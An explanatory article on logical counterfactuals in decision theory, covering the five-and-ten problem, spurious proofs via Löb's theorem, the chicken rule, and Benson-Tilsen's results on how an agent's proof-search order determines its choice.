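# How an agent can reason about actions it will not take without deriving contradictions

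## Why is it hard to suppose that a known program does something else?

Decision theory studies how an agent (a person, a firm, a computer program) should choose among actions. In most versions, the agent lists the available actions, works out what would happen if it took each one, and takes the one with the best result. The second step depends on suppositions, which are statements assumed in order to see what follows from them. All but one of these suppositions are false, since the agent will take only one action. People handle this easily, but it becomes a formal problem when the agent is a program that can work out its own behaviour. The supposition "I take the other action" then contradicts something the program can prove, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, including absurd reasons for rejecting good actions.

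Much of the work on this problem comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, and draws on older results in mathematical logic. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) state the difficulty simply. A deterministic decision procedure in a deterministic environment selects exactly one action. Evaluating any other action requires describing an environment in which a deterministic part of it does something it doesn't do, and they knew of no satisfactory theory of how to construct such an environment.

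### Five dollars or ten

The usual example is an easy choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, made by an agent that cares only about the money. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) models the situation as two programs. The agent's program, A(), outputs 5 or 10, and the universe's program, U(), outputs the resulting utility, which is 10 if A() outputs 10 and 5 if A() outputs 5. Neither program takes input or uses randomness, and A() can read the full text of both. Any program can get access to its own code, even in a programming language with no built-in command for it, by the recursion theorem, which is covered in a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare.

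Suppose that A() outputs 5, the worse choice. (The argument is the same with the numbers exchanged.) Then "A() = 10" is false, and different past events would not have made it true. The text of a deterministic program determines its output just as the rules of arithmetic determine a product, so supposing that A() outputs 10 is like supposing that 7 × 8 = 54.

This problem doesn't arise in most of decision theory, because the agent stands outside its environment. Demski and Garrabrant compare such an agent to someone playing a video game. The game is a function from button presses to pictures on a screen, and the player can ask what the function would return for presses that nobody will ever make. U() is not such a function, because the agent is part of it and there is no input to vary. A designer can recover the function by replacing A() with a different program, which is why "taking the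 $10 is better" looks obvious to the designer. But a designer who can swap agents has already divided the universe into the agent and everything else. Demski and Garrabrant consider that division most of the work, and A() has to make it from inside the universe.

They are bothered that it is still unclear what "the consequences of an action" means, even though everything about this small world is known and the task is to pick the larger pile of money. They are not predicting that foreseeing their own choices will seriously impair real machines.

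### Two standard readings of "if"

Classical logic reads "if A then B" as "either A is false, or B is true". This reading, called material implication, makes the conditional false only when A is true and B is false. It works well in mathematics. For example, "if a number is divisible by 4, it is even" should hold for every number, and it holds for 3 because 3 is not divisible by 4. Logicians call a conditional vacuously true when it counts as true only because its "if" part is false or impossible.

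With an agent that outputs 5, the convention gives these results:

- "If A() = 10 then U() = 10" is true.
- "If A() = 10 then U() = 0" is true.
- "If A() = 10 then U() = −1,000,000" is true.

An agent that compares actions by looking for true conditionals can find ones that assign any payoff to the action it doesn't take. The three statements don't contradict one another, so the agent gets no warning. Together they entail only that A() does not output 10, which is correct.

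The error can make an action look better than it is, as well as worse. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always outputs Low, in a world where High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. To find the best choice "available" to this program, they run a search that starts from the best outcome and looks for a choice that provably leads to it. Since the program provably never outputs Med, "if it outputs Med, the payoff is 3" is provable, and the search may recommend Med because of a payoff that only High yields.

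The other standard tool is conditional probability. The probability of B given A is the probability that both hold, divided by the probability of A:

P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

For a fair die, the probability of a six given an even number is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. An agent that is certain it will take the $5 assigns probability 0 to "I take the $10", and therefore also to "I take the $10 and end up with $10". The same division then gives 0/0, which is undefined. Conditional probability therefore gives the agent no answer about what happens if it takes the $10, unlike material implication, which makes every answer true.

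Standard probability theory assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, and the output of a known deterministic program is a logical truth. As Demski and Garrabrant observe, a Bayesian agent, which reasons by the standard rules of probability, should therefore know its own action if it knows its own source code. If the agent is instead slightly unsure what it will do, the probability of an outcome given an action it probably won't take is well defined, but its value is not guaranteed to be sensible.

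### How a contradiction spreads

Vacuous truth is a fact about which conditionals are true. A reasoning program works with proofs, so it matters that the bad conditionals are also easy to derive. The principle of explosion, the rule that any statement whatever follows from a contradiction, takes four lines. Here A and B are any two statements (the program keeps its brackets):

1. A. (Premise.)
2. Not-A. (Premise.)
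3. A or B. (From line 1, by disjunction introduction: if a statement holds, then so does "that statement or any other".)
4. B. (From lines 2 and 3, by disjunctive syllogism: one of the two holds, it isn't A, so it is B.)

To evaluate the $10, the agent supposes line 1, "A() outputs 10". It has proved line 2, "A() does not output 10", from its source code. Let B be "U() outputs 0". Four lines later, the agent has derived B from its supposition, so it can write down "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" as a theorem. The derivation doesn't use the code of U() or any facts about bills or money.

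The agent can also read U() and derive "if A() = 10 then U() = 10". The agent ought to use this theorem, but classical logic gives no way to distinguish it from the other.

Mathematicians often look for this kind of contradiction on purpose. To show that the square root of 2 is not a ratio of whole numbers, they suppose that it is, derive a contradiction, and reject the supposition. An agent weighing an action, however, needs to use its supposition to work out the action's payoff before reaching a contradiction.

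### Peano Arithmetic and its limits

To make "the agent can prove" exact, the literature usually gives the agent Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard formal theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Norrish's *Gödel II* builds PA by adding induction to Q, a small set of basic axioms of arithmetic. Induction is the principle that if a property holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every natural number. This adds infinitely many axioms, one for each property, but a computer can still recognise an axiom and check a proof.

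We can use a theory of numbers to reason about programs by coding program texts and proofs as numbers. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* shows that any theory at least as strong as Q can represent every computable function. So if A() halts with output 5, PA proves that A() = 5, and it also proves that A() ≠ 10. The obvious proof traces the program's run step by step, so it is at least as long as the run, and an agent cannot find it before acting. The danger is that the agent might find a shorter proof of the same conclusion.

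The symbol □ abbreviates provability: □P means "P is provable", in PA unless another theory is named. Since a proof is a coded number, □P is itself a statement of arithmetic ("some number codes a proof of P"), and PA can reason about it. Three facts, the provability conditions, govern how it does so:

- (a) If PA proves P, then PA proves □P. For example, PA proves 2 + 2 = 4, and it also proves that 2 + 2 = 4 is provable, because checking a proof is just calculation.
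- (b) PA proves that if □(P → Q) and □P, then □Q. Here the arrow is "if … then". One can join a proof of P to a proof of P → Q and get a proof of Q.
- (c) PA proves that if □P, then □□P. This is fact (a), carried out inside PA.

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property. For example, the theory formed by adding the false axiom "PA proves 0 = 1" to PA is unsound, but it is still consistent if PA is.

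The reason is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931. A consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency if it is at least as strong as PA and a computer can recognise its axioms. PA therefore cannot prove the true statement "PA does not prove 0 = 1". If adding the false axiom above to PA led to a contradiction, PA could refute that axiom and so prove its own consistency, which the theorem rules out. A stronger theory such as standard set theory can prove that PA is consistent, but it cannot prove its own consistency.

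Löb's theorem generalises this. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable. Martin Löb's answer, published in 1955, applies to any sentence P. **If PA proves "if P is provable, then P" (□P → P), then PA proves P.**

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, everything PA proves is true of the natural numbers, so □P → P is true for every P. Yet PA can prove □P → P only when it can prove P itself. For example, PA proves 2 + 2 = 4, so it also proves "if 2 + 2 = 4 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 4". The conditional "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" is also true, because 0 = 1 is not provable, but PA cannot prove this conditional without also proving 0 = 1. The conditional is equivalent to the statement that PA is consistent, so Gödel's second theorem follows as a special case.

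### Why Löb's theorem holds

The proof resembles Curry's paradox. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose that S is true. Then if S is true, Santa Claus exists. Since we supposed that S is true, it follows that Santa Claus exists. This proves that if S is true, then Santa Claus exists. But that is S itself, so S is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

PA cannot define "true" for its own sentences, which blocks the joke. It can define "provable". A result called the diagonal lemma then supplies a sentence S that PA proves equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Assume that PA proves □P → P. Then PA proves each of the following lines in turn:

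1. S ↔ (□S → P). (The diagonal lemma; the double arrow means "if and only if".)
2. □S → □(□S → P). (From step 1, by (a) and (b).)
3. □S → (□□S → □P). (From step 2, by (b).)
4. □S → □□S. (By (c).)
5. □S → □P. (From steps 3 and 4.)
6. □S → P. (From step 5 and the assumption □P → P.)
7. S. (From steps 1 and 6: step 6 is exactly what S is equivalent to.)
8. □S. (From step 7, by (a).)
9. P. (From steps 6 and 8.)

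Steps 1 to 5 hold for any P and show only that if S is provable, so is P. The argument then depends on step 6, which infers P from "P is provable". Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* identifies this inference as the error in the Santa Claus argument and explains why PA does not allow it in general. □P means that some number codes a proof of P. But PA's axioms also hold in structures that contain "nonstandard" numbers beyond all the ordinary ones, and such a number might code a "proof" with infinitely many steps, which is not a real proof.

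For most mathematics this is a curiosity, but it causes problems when a program acts on what it proves. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announces Patrick LaVictoire's introduction to Löb's theorem, the theorem illustrates the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. If finding a proof of P makes an agent act, and the action makes P true, then "if P is provable, then P" may be provable, in which case P is provable too by Löb's theorem. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that takes the $5 for this reason.

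### Matches and programs

These problems would matter little if another reading of "if" avoided them, and philosophers have had one for everyday counterfactuals for decades. Suppose nobody struck a particular match. On the material reading, "if someone had struck the match, it would have lit" is vacuously true, but so is "if someone had struck the match, it would have turned into a frog". The best-known remedy, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, uses possible worlds, which are complete and consistent ways things might have been. It evaluates each sentence in the worlds where someone strikes the match and which otherwise resemble ours as closely as possible. If the match is dry and there is oxygen in the room, it lights in those worlds and does not become a frog, so the first sentence is true and the second is false. The method works because a hand could have moved differently without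 changing any fact of arithmetic.

"If A() output 10, U() would output 10" is instead a logical counterfactual, a claim about what would follow if a logically false statement were true. Arithmetic is the same in every consistent world, so the example's A() doesn't output 10 in any of them. That means there are no worlds to inspect, and any claim about all the members of an empty collection is vacuously true. The possible-worlds account therefore makes the counterfactual vacuously true, which is the result it was invented to avoid. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that the need to reason about logically impossible "possibilities" rules out most existing accounts of counterfactuals.

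There are consistent worlds in which the agent's computer malfunctions and its arm picks up the $10, but in those worlds the computer has failed to run A() correctly, and A() still equals 5. Supposing a malfunction also means supposing any other effects the malfunction would have, and any other copy of A() in the universe would still output 5.

It is also unclear how much else should change when we suppose something false. If 7 × 8 were 54, would 8 × 7 be 54 as well? Would 7 × 9 be 61? If we keep the rest of arithmetic, we get a contradiction, and if we then accept everything that follows from it, we have to accept every statement, which logicians call explosion. A usable answer has to change some other facts but not all of them, and requiring consistency doesn't determine which. Some philosophers add impossible worlds to the possible ones, but this leaves open which impossible worlds count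 as close to ours. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic an algorithm would break if it output something else, and what would happen to other algorithms. They are not sure that the question is meaningful.

Still, people seem able to suppose that they will do something else. Someone about to take the $10, if asked what would happen if they took the $5, will probably answer that they would have five dollars. If they think harder about themselves, they may give an odder answer, such as Demski and Garrabrant's example, "I'd have to be blind!" This answer is harmless because it concerns the worse bill, and the person still takes the $10. A formal agent can instead make the absurd prediction about the $10 and take the $5, knowing that it does so.

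## How can a sound reasoner prove that the better action is worse?

The agent that takes the $5 is a short program, and it looks sensible. The universe is the same as before: U() returns 10 if A() = 10, and 5 if A() = 5. Demski and Garrabrant give the agent these instructions:

- For some fixed time, search for proofs of sentences of the form "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
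- If the search finds a proof in which x is greater than y, return 5.
- Otherwise, return 10.

The agent takes the $10 unless it can prove that the $5 is better. If the search for a proof goes on long enough, the agent always finds one and takes the $5, even though the $10 is better. This is the five-and-ten problem.

### The proof, line by line

Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". In P, x is 5 and y is 0, so a proof of P makes the agent return 5. PA proves each of the following lines:

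1. If A() = 5, then U() = 5. (From the text of U.)
2. If A() = 5, then A() ≠ 10. (A program has only one output.)
3. If A() = 5, then "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" holds. (From line 2. **This line uses vacuous truth**: the inner conditional holds because its "if" part is false.)
4. If A() = 5, then P. (From lines 1 and 3.)
5. If □P, then A() = 5. (From the text of A: if there is a proof of P, the search finds it and the program returns 5.)
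6. If □P, then P. (From lines 5 and 4.)
7. P. (From line 6. **This line uses Löb's theorem.**)
8. □P. (From line 7, since PA can check its own proofs.)
9. A() = 5. (From lines 5 and 8.)

The reasoning up to line 6 is ordinary. We can see from the two programs that a proof of P would lead the agent to take the $5, and that taking the $5 would make P true. We can't tell from this alone whether a proof of P exists, but Löb's theorem implies that one does.

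The agent searches for a limited time, and a proof it never reaches has no effect on it, so □P in line 5 has to mean "P has a proof within the agent's limit". Löb's theorem has a version for proofs of bounded length, which works when the bound is large enough. This is why the agent fails only if it searches for long enough, so more computing time makes it perform worse.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars*, gives a simpler version of the argument. An agent can drink coffee, worth 1, or kill itself, worth −100. Its rule is to kill itself if it can prove that it will, and otherwise to drink the coffee. A proof that it will kill itself would make it do so, and therefore, by Löb's theorem, it does. Nobody would write this rule on purpose, because a proof that one will do something is no reason to do it. But the five-and-ten agent in effect follows the same rule,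 since it takes the $5 if it can prove that it will. Lines 1 to 4 turn any proof of "A() = 5" into a proof of P, and a proof of P makes the agent return 5.

### PA proves nothing false

P is true, so the agent's proof of it doesn't show that anything is wrong with PA. The first half of P holds because the agent outputs 5 and the universe outputs 5. The second half holds vacuously because the agent doesn't output 10.

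The agent may well find the straightforward proof of "if A() = 10 then U() = 10" too. The two theorems about the $10 are still compatible, because the agent doesn't take it. A mathematician who checked the agent's work would find no mistake. Every further fact about A() and U() is consistent with P, so the agent can't escape by learning more or thinking for longer, as Demski and Garrabrant point out.

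The agent makes P true by acting on it. It takes the $5 because it has proved P, and the second half of P is true because it takes the $5. A rumour that a bank will fail can also make itself true, if it leads depositors to withdraw their money. But somebody has to start the rumour, whereas the agent gets its proof from Löb's theorem without anyone first believing P.

Soundness does protect the agent from overestimating an action's payoff. Vladimir Slepnev described an early agent of this type in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). It searches for proofs, up to a maximum length, of statements of the form "if the agent returns a, the utility is u", then takes the action with the largest u it found. Slepnev argued that the theorem behind the chosen action must be right about the payoff, because taking the action makes the "if" part true, and a wrong payoff would then mean that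 PA had proved something false. The agent therefore can't prove an absurdly high payoff for an action, since it would take the action and refute the prediction. But if it proves an absurdly low payoff, it avoids the action, so the prediction is never refuted.

One of the first comments on Slepnev's post showed how this can go wrong. Suppose action 1 would yield 1000 and action 2 would yield 5, and the agent gets its beliefs from a separate module. The module assigns near-certainty to the claims that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 1, and that if it takes action 2, it gets 5. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, and both conditionals turn out to be true. A reply concluded that such a module can be "100% truthful and evil at the same time".

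Demski and Garrabrant call the agent's proof of P a spurious proof, and use "spurious counterfactual" for the wider problem, which also affects agents that don't work by proofs. LessWrong's *Spurious Counterfactuals* restricts the term to evaluations of an action that are too low and that the agent can prove only because they are self-fulfilling.

### What the agent has to know about its own search

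If PA is consistent, the reasoning that proves the agent takes the $5 cannot also prove that it takes the $10. Let P′ be the mirror image of P: "if A() = 10 then U() = 10, and if A() = 5 then U() = 0". If the same nine lines worked for P′, PA would prove both A() = 5 and A() = 10, which is a contradiction.

Eigil Rischel raised this puzzle in the comments on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), the LessWrong version of the same material, and worked out the answer with another commenter, Gurkenglas. The mirror argument fails at line 5. The agent returns 5 if it finds even one proof that favours the $5, and returns 10 only if it finds no such proof. A proof of P′ rules out a proof of P only if PA is consistent, and PA can't prove its own consistency. So "if □P′, then A() = 10" is not a theorem, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

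The agent therefore treats its two actions differently. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 otherwise. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" here. A fairer agent would look for any proofs about what its actions lead to and take the action with the better result.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, examines an agent of this kind. (UDT is updateless decision theory, a proposal for problems in which other parts of the world depend on what the agent's algorithm would do.) For each action, the agent looks for a proof of "if I take this action, the utility is u" and records the u in the first proof it finds. It then takes the action with the highest recorded utility. The argument that it takes the $5 looks like this, with two steps starred:

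1. PA proves "if A() = 5 then U() = 5".
2. (\*) The agent finds this proof.
3. Suppose PA proves A() = 5. Then PA proves A() ≠ 10.
4. On the same supposition, PA proves "if A() = 10 then U() = 0", because the "if" part is provably false.
5. (\*) On the same supposition, the agent finds the proof of "if A() = 10 then U() = 0".
6. So if PA proves A() = 5, the agent compares 5 with 0 and returns 5.
7. PA can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem PA proves A() = 5.

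Both starred steps assume that if a proof exists, the agent will find it first. But there is also an ordinary proof that taking the $10 yields 10, and if the agent finds it before the spurious one, it records 10 and step 6 fails. The starred steps can't always be valid, because swapping the two actions would then prove A() = 10 as well. They are valid if the agent knows enough about the order of its own search. In particular, it has to know that any proof of "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" would come before a proof giving the $10 some other payoff.

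Benson-Tilsen makes the order explicit by giving the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that answers at once whether PA proves a given statement. For each action, the agent goes through a list of possible payoffs in order, asks the oracle about each, and records the first one that gets a yes.

Suppose that the list for the $5 starts with 5 and the list for the $10 starts with 0. If PA proves that the agent takes the $5, the oracle's first answer about the $10 is yes, so the agent records 0 for the $10. It records 5 for the $5 and therefore takes the $5. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that if it proves the agent takes the $5, then the agent takes the $5. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that the agent takes the $5.

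Now suppose 10 is at the top of the list for the $10. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take the $10, the agent would record 10 as its payoff, since everything follows from a false "if" part, and would then take it. PA would have proved a falsehood. Because PA is sound, no such proof exists, and the agent takes the $10. The world, the logic and the rule for comparing payoffs are the same in both cases, so the $5 difference comes only from which payoff the agent checks first.

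Benson-Tilsen concludes that it seems dangerous for an agent to know its own search order, and proves that an order is safe in every case the model covers only if it is equivalent to the chicken rule, under which the agent immediately takes any action it proves it won't take.

### Slepnev's proof-hunting program

Slepnev had already shown that an unfavourable search can mislead an agent that checks every proof it uses. Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that spurious proofs were a danger for such agents, and Vladimir Nesov and a commenter called orthonormal asked for a formal version. Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, supplied one in March 2012 in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*.

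In this example, action 1 yields a utility of 5 and any other action yields 10. The agent first receives a candidate proof from another program, Q, and checks whether it validly proves that some action a is the best. Proving this means proving "if the agent takes a, the utility is u, and if it doesn't, the utility is at most u". If the proof is valid, the agent takes a. Otherwise, it solves the problem by its own means.

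Let X be the statement "if the agent takes action 1, the utility is 5, and if it doesn't, the utility is at most 5". Q goes through all possible proofs, ignores everything that isn't a proof of X, and hands over a proof of X if it finds one. The argument then goes as follows:

- Suppose X is provable. Q goes through every proof, so it eventually finds a proof of X and passes it on.
- The agent checks the proof, finds that it is valid, and takes action 1.
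- The utility is 5, so the first half of X is true. The agent has taken action 1, so the second half is vacuously true.
- So if X is provable, X is true. PA can carry out this reasoning, and by Löb's theorem X is provable.

Q therefore finds its proof, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 5 instead of 10.

Slepnev's first draft of the programs had no Q. The agent received a proof P about what it would do on receiving P, but a proof can't contain a statement that quotes the entire proof. Q solves this because its text is short, and the proof can refer to itself as "whatever Q outputs".

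It is now easy to show that the agent gets the proof if one exists, because Q searches for a proof of only one sentence and nothing else can stop it early. In a comment, Nesov attributed the danger to the fact that Q rejects legitimate proofs and the agent acts on Q's output. An ordinary search would accept any proof of the right form.

Checking proofs doesn't protect this agent from a dishonest source, though it usually protects us, since a valid proof is valid whoever supplies it. Q passes on only valid proofs, yet Slepnev concludes that valid mathematical arguments can make such an agent choose arbitrary actions. Q is very slow because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length. Slepnev asked whether a faster program could write the self-referential proof directly, but the discussion produced only a sketch of one.

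### Searching for short proofs first

Few people would connect their agent to a program like Q, and Slepnev worried more that a designer might build a badly behaved search by accident. The most natural search tries short proofs first, and this works in the simple five-and-ten problem. Proving that the $10 yields 10 takes only a few lines about the text of U, while the spurious proof is much longer because it has to describe the agent's search and go through Löb's theorem. The agent therefore finds the shorter proofs first and takes the $10.

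The honest proof is short only if the universe is easy to predict. Slepnev suggests adding a long and complicated computation to U just before it returns 10. An honest proof about the $10 must then cover this computation, which makes the proof longer. The spurious proof stays about the same length because it relies only on the fact that the agent takes the $5, not on what U does when the agent takes the $10. If the computation is long enough, the spurious proof is the shorter one. Demski and Garrabrant make the same point about any universe that is provably equivalent to the simple one but harder to predict.

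If the complicated branch returns 0 instead of 10, the agent may take the better action because of a spurious proof. Its choice is then correct, so observing the choice alone would not reveal the fault.

This argument has a gap. A spurious proof works only if PA can show that the agent will act on it, and an agent that stops at the first suitable proof might stop at a different one. Orthonormal asked whether anyone could write a universe in which a plain shortest-first agent is guaranteed to find a particular spurious proof first, and Slepnev didn't know. A commenter called gRR proposed several universes that search for proofs themselves, but Slepnev found gaps in the arguments for them. One proposal was abandoned when gRR noticed that its universe would withhold the $10 from every agent, however the agent reasoned. The comparison of lengths is a good reason to distrust shortest-first search,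 but it doesn't prove that such an agent takes the $5.

The agent could also keep every proof it finds until its time runs out, then act on the one with the highest utility. This solves the five-and-ten problem if the agent has enough time to find the proof that taking the $10 yields $10. Demski recommended this approach in the comments on *Decision Theory*, but warned that it gives bad results in the Troll Bridge problem.

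### Is the agent rigged?

Many readers suspect that the result comes from a strange choice of agent. The LessWrong post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* makes this objection most fully, focusing on the line "if P is provable, the agent takes the $5". If the agent acts on the first proof that favours either action, PA can't prove the line, because it would have to prove that no proof favouring the $10 comes earlier. If the agent looks only for a proof of P, PA can prove the line, but only because the agent was designed to search for one arbitrary sentence. This second agent can only take the $5 or run forever, so it is unsurprising that it doesn't take the $10.

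This describes Slepnev's Q quite well, but it doesn't fit Demski and Garrabrant's agent, which considers all nine combinations of x and y, stops after a fixed time, and takes the $10 if it has found no proof favouring the $5. PA can still prove the crucial line, because no other proof can override one that favours the $5.

The agent is still lopsided, but there are good reasons to build agents that way. In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, Fallenstein compares three designs. A satisficer takes an action once it has proved that the action yields at least some fixed utility, such as 7. It is safe because it relies only on a conditional about the action it takes, so the "if" part is true. A maximiser compares all its actions, so it also relies on conditionals about actions it won't take, and these can be vacuous.

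The problem persists for realistic agents, which can rarely prove that an action is the best of all. Fallenstein's third design, the "meliorizer", shows why. It follows a cautious and practical rule, taking a fallback action unless it can prove within a time limit that some other action is better. Demski and Garrabrant's agent follows essentially the same rule, with the $10 as its fallback, and Fallenstein notes that Slepnev's construction is easy to adapt to the meliorizer.

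Ian Televan made a different complaint under *Decision Theory*. He argued that the program hasn't failed, because it was written to output 5 if it finds a certain kind of proof, not to maximise utility, and it does exactly that. Demski agreed that the program doesn't miscalculate a maximum, but replied that its designer wants it to do well and it does badly. The code looks reasonable to anyone who hasn't come across spurious proofs, and according to Demski, somebody once seriously proposed something like it.

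These replies don't show that every proof-searching agent takes the $5. A reply to *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* says that the breakdown is "not at all inevitable", and that one usually has to alter an algorithm before one can test it for the problem. It also argues that the underlying question is not specific to any algorithm. The question is what an agent considering the $5 should suppose about the reasoning that would have led it to take the $5.

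If an agent does act on the first decisive proof it finds, its choice can depend on the order in which it searches through proofs, which its designer may not have thought about. When another commenter, Jozdien, asked Demski what favours the $5 over the $10, Demski answered that the asymmetry has to come from the agent's source code, and that every proof search goes through the proofs in some order. People who build theorem provers normally think of the proofs as existing before the search begins, so they don't expect the search order to affect which theorems are true. They could therefore easily pick a prover that happens to favour the $5.

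## Can an agent protect itself by refusing to prove what it will do?

Suppose an agent has an honest proof that taking the $10 would yield 10 and a spurious proof that it would yield 0. Both can be true only if the agent doesn't take the $10, so the agent can conclude that it won't. The chicken rule, which Vladimir Nesov proposed, targets this conclusion by requiring the agent to take an action as soon as it proves that it won't take that action.

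The name comes from the game in which two drivers steer towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Here the agent plays against the theory it uses for its proofs. If the theory contained a proof that the agent won't take the $10, the agent would take it, making the proof's conclusion false. A sound theory can't contain such a proof, so the agent never has to take the $10 for this reason.

Nesov worked out the rule in about April 2011 for agents without special powers. Slepnev (2011) published it for a simpler setting in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* and credited the basic idea to Nesov and himself. In that setting, the agent and the universe can both consult a halting oracle, a device that determines whether any given program will eventually stop. No real program can do this for every case. The agent can also use the oracle to find out whether a statement is provable, by asking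 about a program that searches all possible proofs and stops when it finds a proof of that statement.

Let S be a formal theory such as PA. The agent follows three steps:

1. If S proves A() ≠ a for some action a, return a.
2. For each action a, find a utility u such that S proves "if A() = a then U() = u". If some action has no such u, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest utility found in step 2.

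### One box or two

Slepnev tests the agent on Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in 1969. The agent can take either both of two boxes or only the second. The first box always holds $1,000. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. Taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than the second box contains, but if the predictor is accurate, an agent that takes both gets only $1,000.

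In Slepnev's version the prediction is perfect, because the universe runs A() to fill the boxes and runs it again to determine which boxes the agent takes. Let A() = 1 mean taking the second box alone and A() = 2 mean taking both. Two lemmas show that the agent takes only the second box.

**Lemma 1: S proves that A() = 1 yields 1,000,000 and that A() = 2 yields 1,000.** This follows from the text of U() alone. If A() = 1, U() fills the second box and pays out the $1,000,000 in it. If A() = 2, U() leaves the second box empty and pays out the $1,000 in the first.

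**Lemma 2: S proves no other utility for either action.** Suppose S proved "if A() = 1 then U() = 42". By Lemma 1, A() = 1 would make U() equal to both 42 and 1,000,000, so S would prove A() ≠ 1. Step 1 would then make the agent return 1, so S would have proved a falsehood, which can't happen if S is sound. The same argument works for A() = 2.

In step 2, the agent therefore finds a value of 1,000,000 for one box and 1,000 for two, so it takes one box. S can't prove Lemma 2, since that would require S to prove that it doesn't prove certain statements, and a theory that proved this would prove its own consistency. We can predict the agent's choice because we assume that S is sound, which S can't prove.

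### Suppositions that don't lead to a contradiction

By the same argument, the agent can suppose that it takes any available action without deriving a contradiction. If adding "A() = a" to S led to a contradiction, S alone would prove A() ≠ a by contradiction. The chicken rule and the soundness of S rule this out for every available action, so only some statements follow from each supposition.

S can't prove the program's output by tracing its run, as PA can for an ordinary program that halts, because the run depends on the oracle. The agent gets past step 1 only if the oracle answers that no proof of A() ≠ a exists. To follow the run further, S would have to prove this answer correct, and it can't do so without proving its own consistency. The universe is still deterministic, but S is too weak to prove what the agent will do.

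The oracle also removes the worry about search order and proof length. Slepnev's earlier agent searched for proofs up to a fixed length, which the universe's program doesn't determine. With the oracle, replacing U() with a much more complicated program doesn't change the agent's choice, as long as S can prove the two programs equivalent. If S proves that some action is the best, the agent takes it.

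One reader of Slepnev's post first thought the rule had solved a long-standing problem, because it gives a consistent theory of the consequences of every action. The reader then became less impressed, because a designer could get much the same result by replacing A() with an equivalent program that can't be analyzed in S. This replacement requires finding every place where the universe depends on A(), which is most of what a theory of counterfactuals was supposed to do. The chicken rule has an advantage here, because the agent can use proofs to find those places.

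The result depends on there being easy proofs of what each action leads to. In the comments, Slepnev called such problems "fair" and distinguished them from problems that are even slightly unfair. The method works when identical programs play a game with identical payoffs, but he had no good account of games with unequal payoffs. If an action has no provable utility, step 2 fails. A reader suggested counting such actions as worth 0. Slepnev agreed that this would work but was uncomfortable calling the resulting agent optimal.

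An agent can also do badly when its proofs are correct. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game of Slepnev's in which a human and an agent each write a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. The human has heard that the agent is an excellent predictor and therefore writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, which is the best reply. The agent is right about the consequences of its actions, but it gets $1 while the less capable player gets $9.

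### Which search orders are safe

Slepnev's agent has an explicit step for playing chicken. Benson-Tilsen proved that trying possible payoffs in a certain order can serve the same purpose, and that every other order is risky. In his two-bill example, the agent records the first utility on each list that the oracle confirms, so the order of the lists can determine which bill it takes. His theorem predicts the agent's choice for any number of actions and any lists.

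The first step is to show that the agent can record only one of two figures for an action. If PA proves that the agent avoids the action, every payoff is provable for that action, so the agent records the first one on the list. Otherwise, the agent records the true utility.

Say that action X dominates action Y if X's true utility and the first utility on X's list are both higher than the first utility on Y's list. Suppose that X dominates Y. If PA proves that the agent won't take Y, the agent records the first utility on Y's list, and whichever utility it records for X is higher, so it doesn't take Y. By Löb's theorem, PA does prove that the agent won't take Y, so the agent rejects Y however good Y is.

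Benson-Tilsen calls an action safe if it dominates every action that is truly better and if no truly worse action dominates it. **The theorem states that exactly one action is safe and that the agent takes it.** (A rule for breaking ties completes the definition.)

The table applies the theorem to the two bills, first with their normal payoffs and then with the payoffs swapped, so that the $5 bill is worth 10 and the $10 bill is worth 5.

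| First utility tried for the $5 bill | First utility tried for the $10 bill | Choice with normal payoffs | Choice with swapped payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | $5 bill (worse) | $5 bill (better) |
| 0 | 5 | $10 bill (better) | $10 bill (worse) |
| 10 | 10 | $10 bill (better) | $5 bill (better) |

With either of the first two orders, the agent takes the same bill whatever the bills are worth, so it does well only by luck. It responds to the payoffs only when it tries the highest utility first for both bills.

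The corollary generalises the last row. If a designer knows the available actions and the possible utilities, but not which action leads to which utility, only one kind of search guarantees the best action. The agent must try the highest possible utility first for every action, or a made-up utility of infinity if there is no highest one. This amounts to playing chicken, because if PA proved that the agent won't take some action, the agent would record the highest possible utility for it. With infinity at the top of each list, the agent would then have to take an action PA had proved it wouldn't take.

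The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The agent has a halting oracle and finitely many actions, and it records one utility for each action.
- PA is sound, and the agent's search order is simple enough for PA to reason about.
- The utility depends only on which action the agent takes, not on how the agent chooses it.
- For each action, PA proves the true statement about its payoff.

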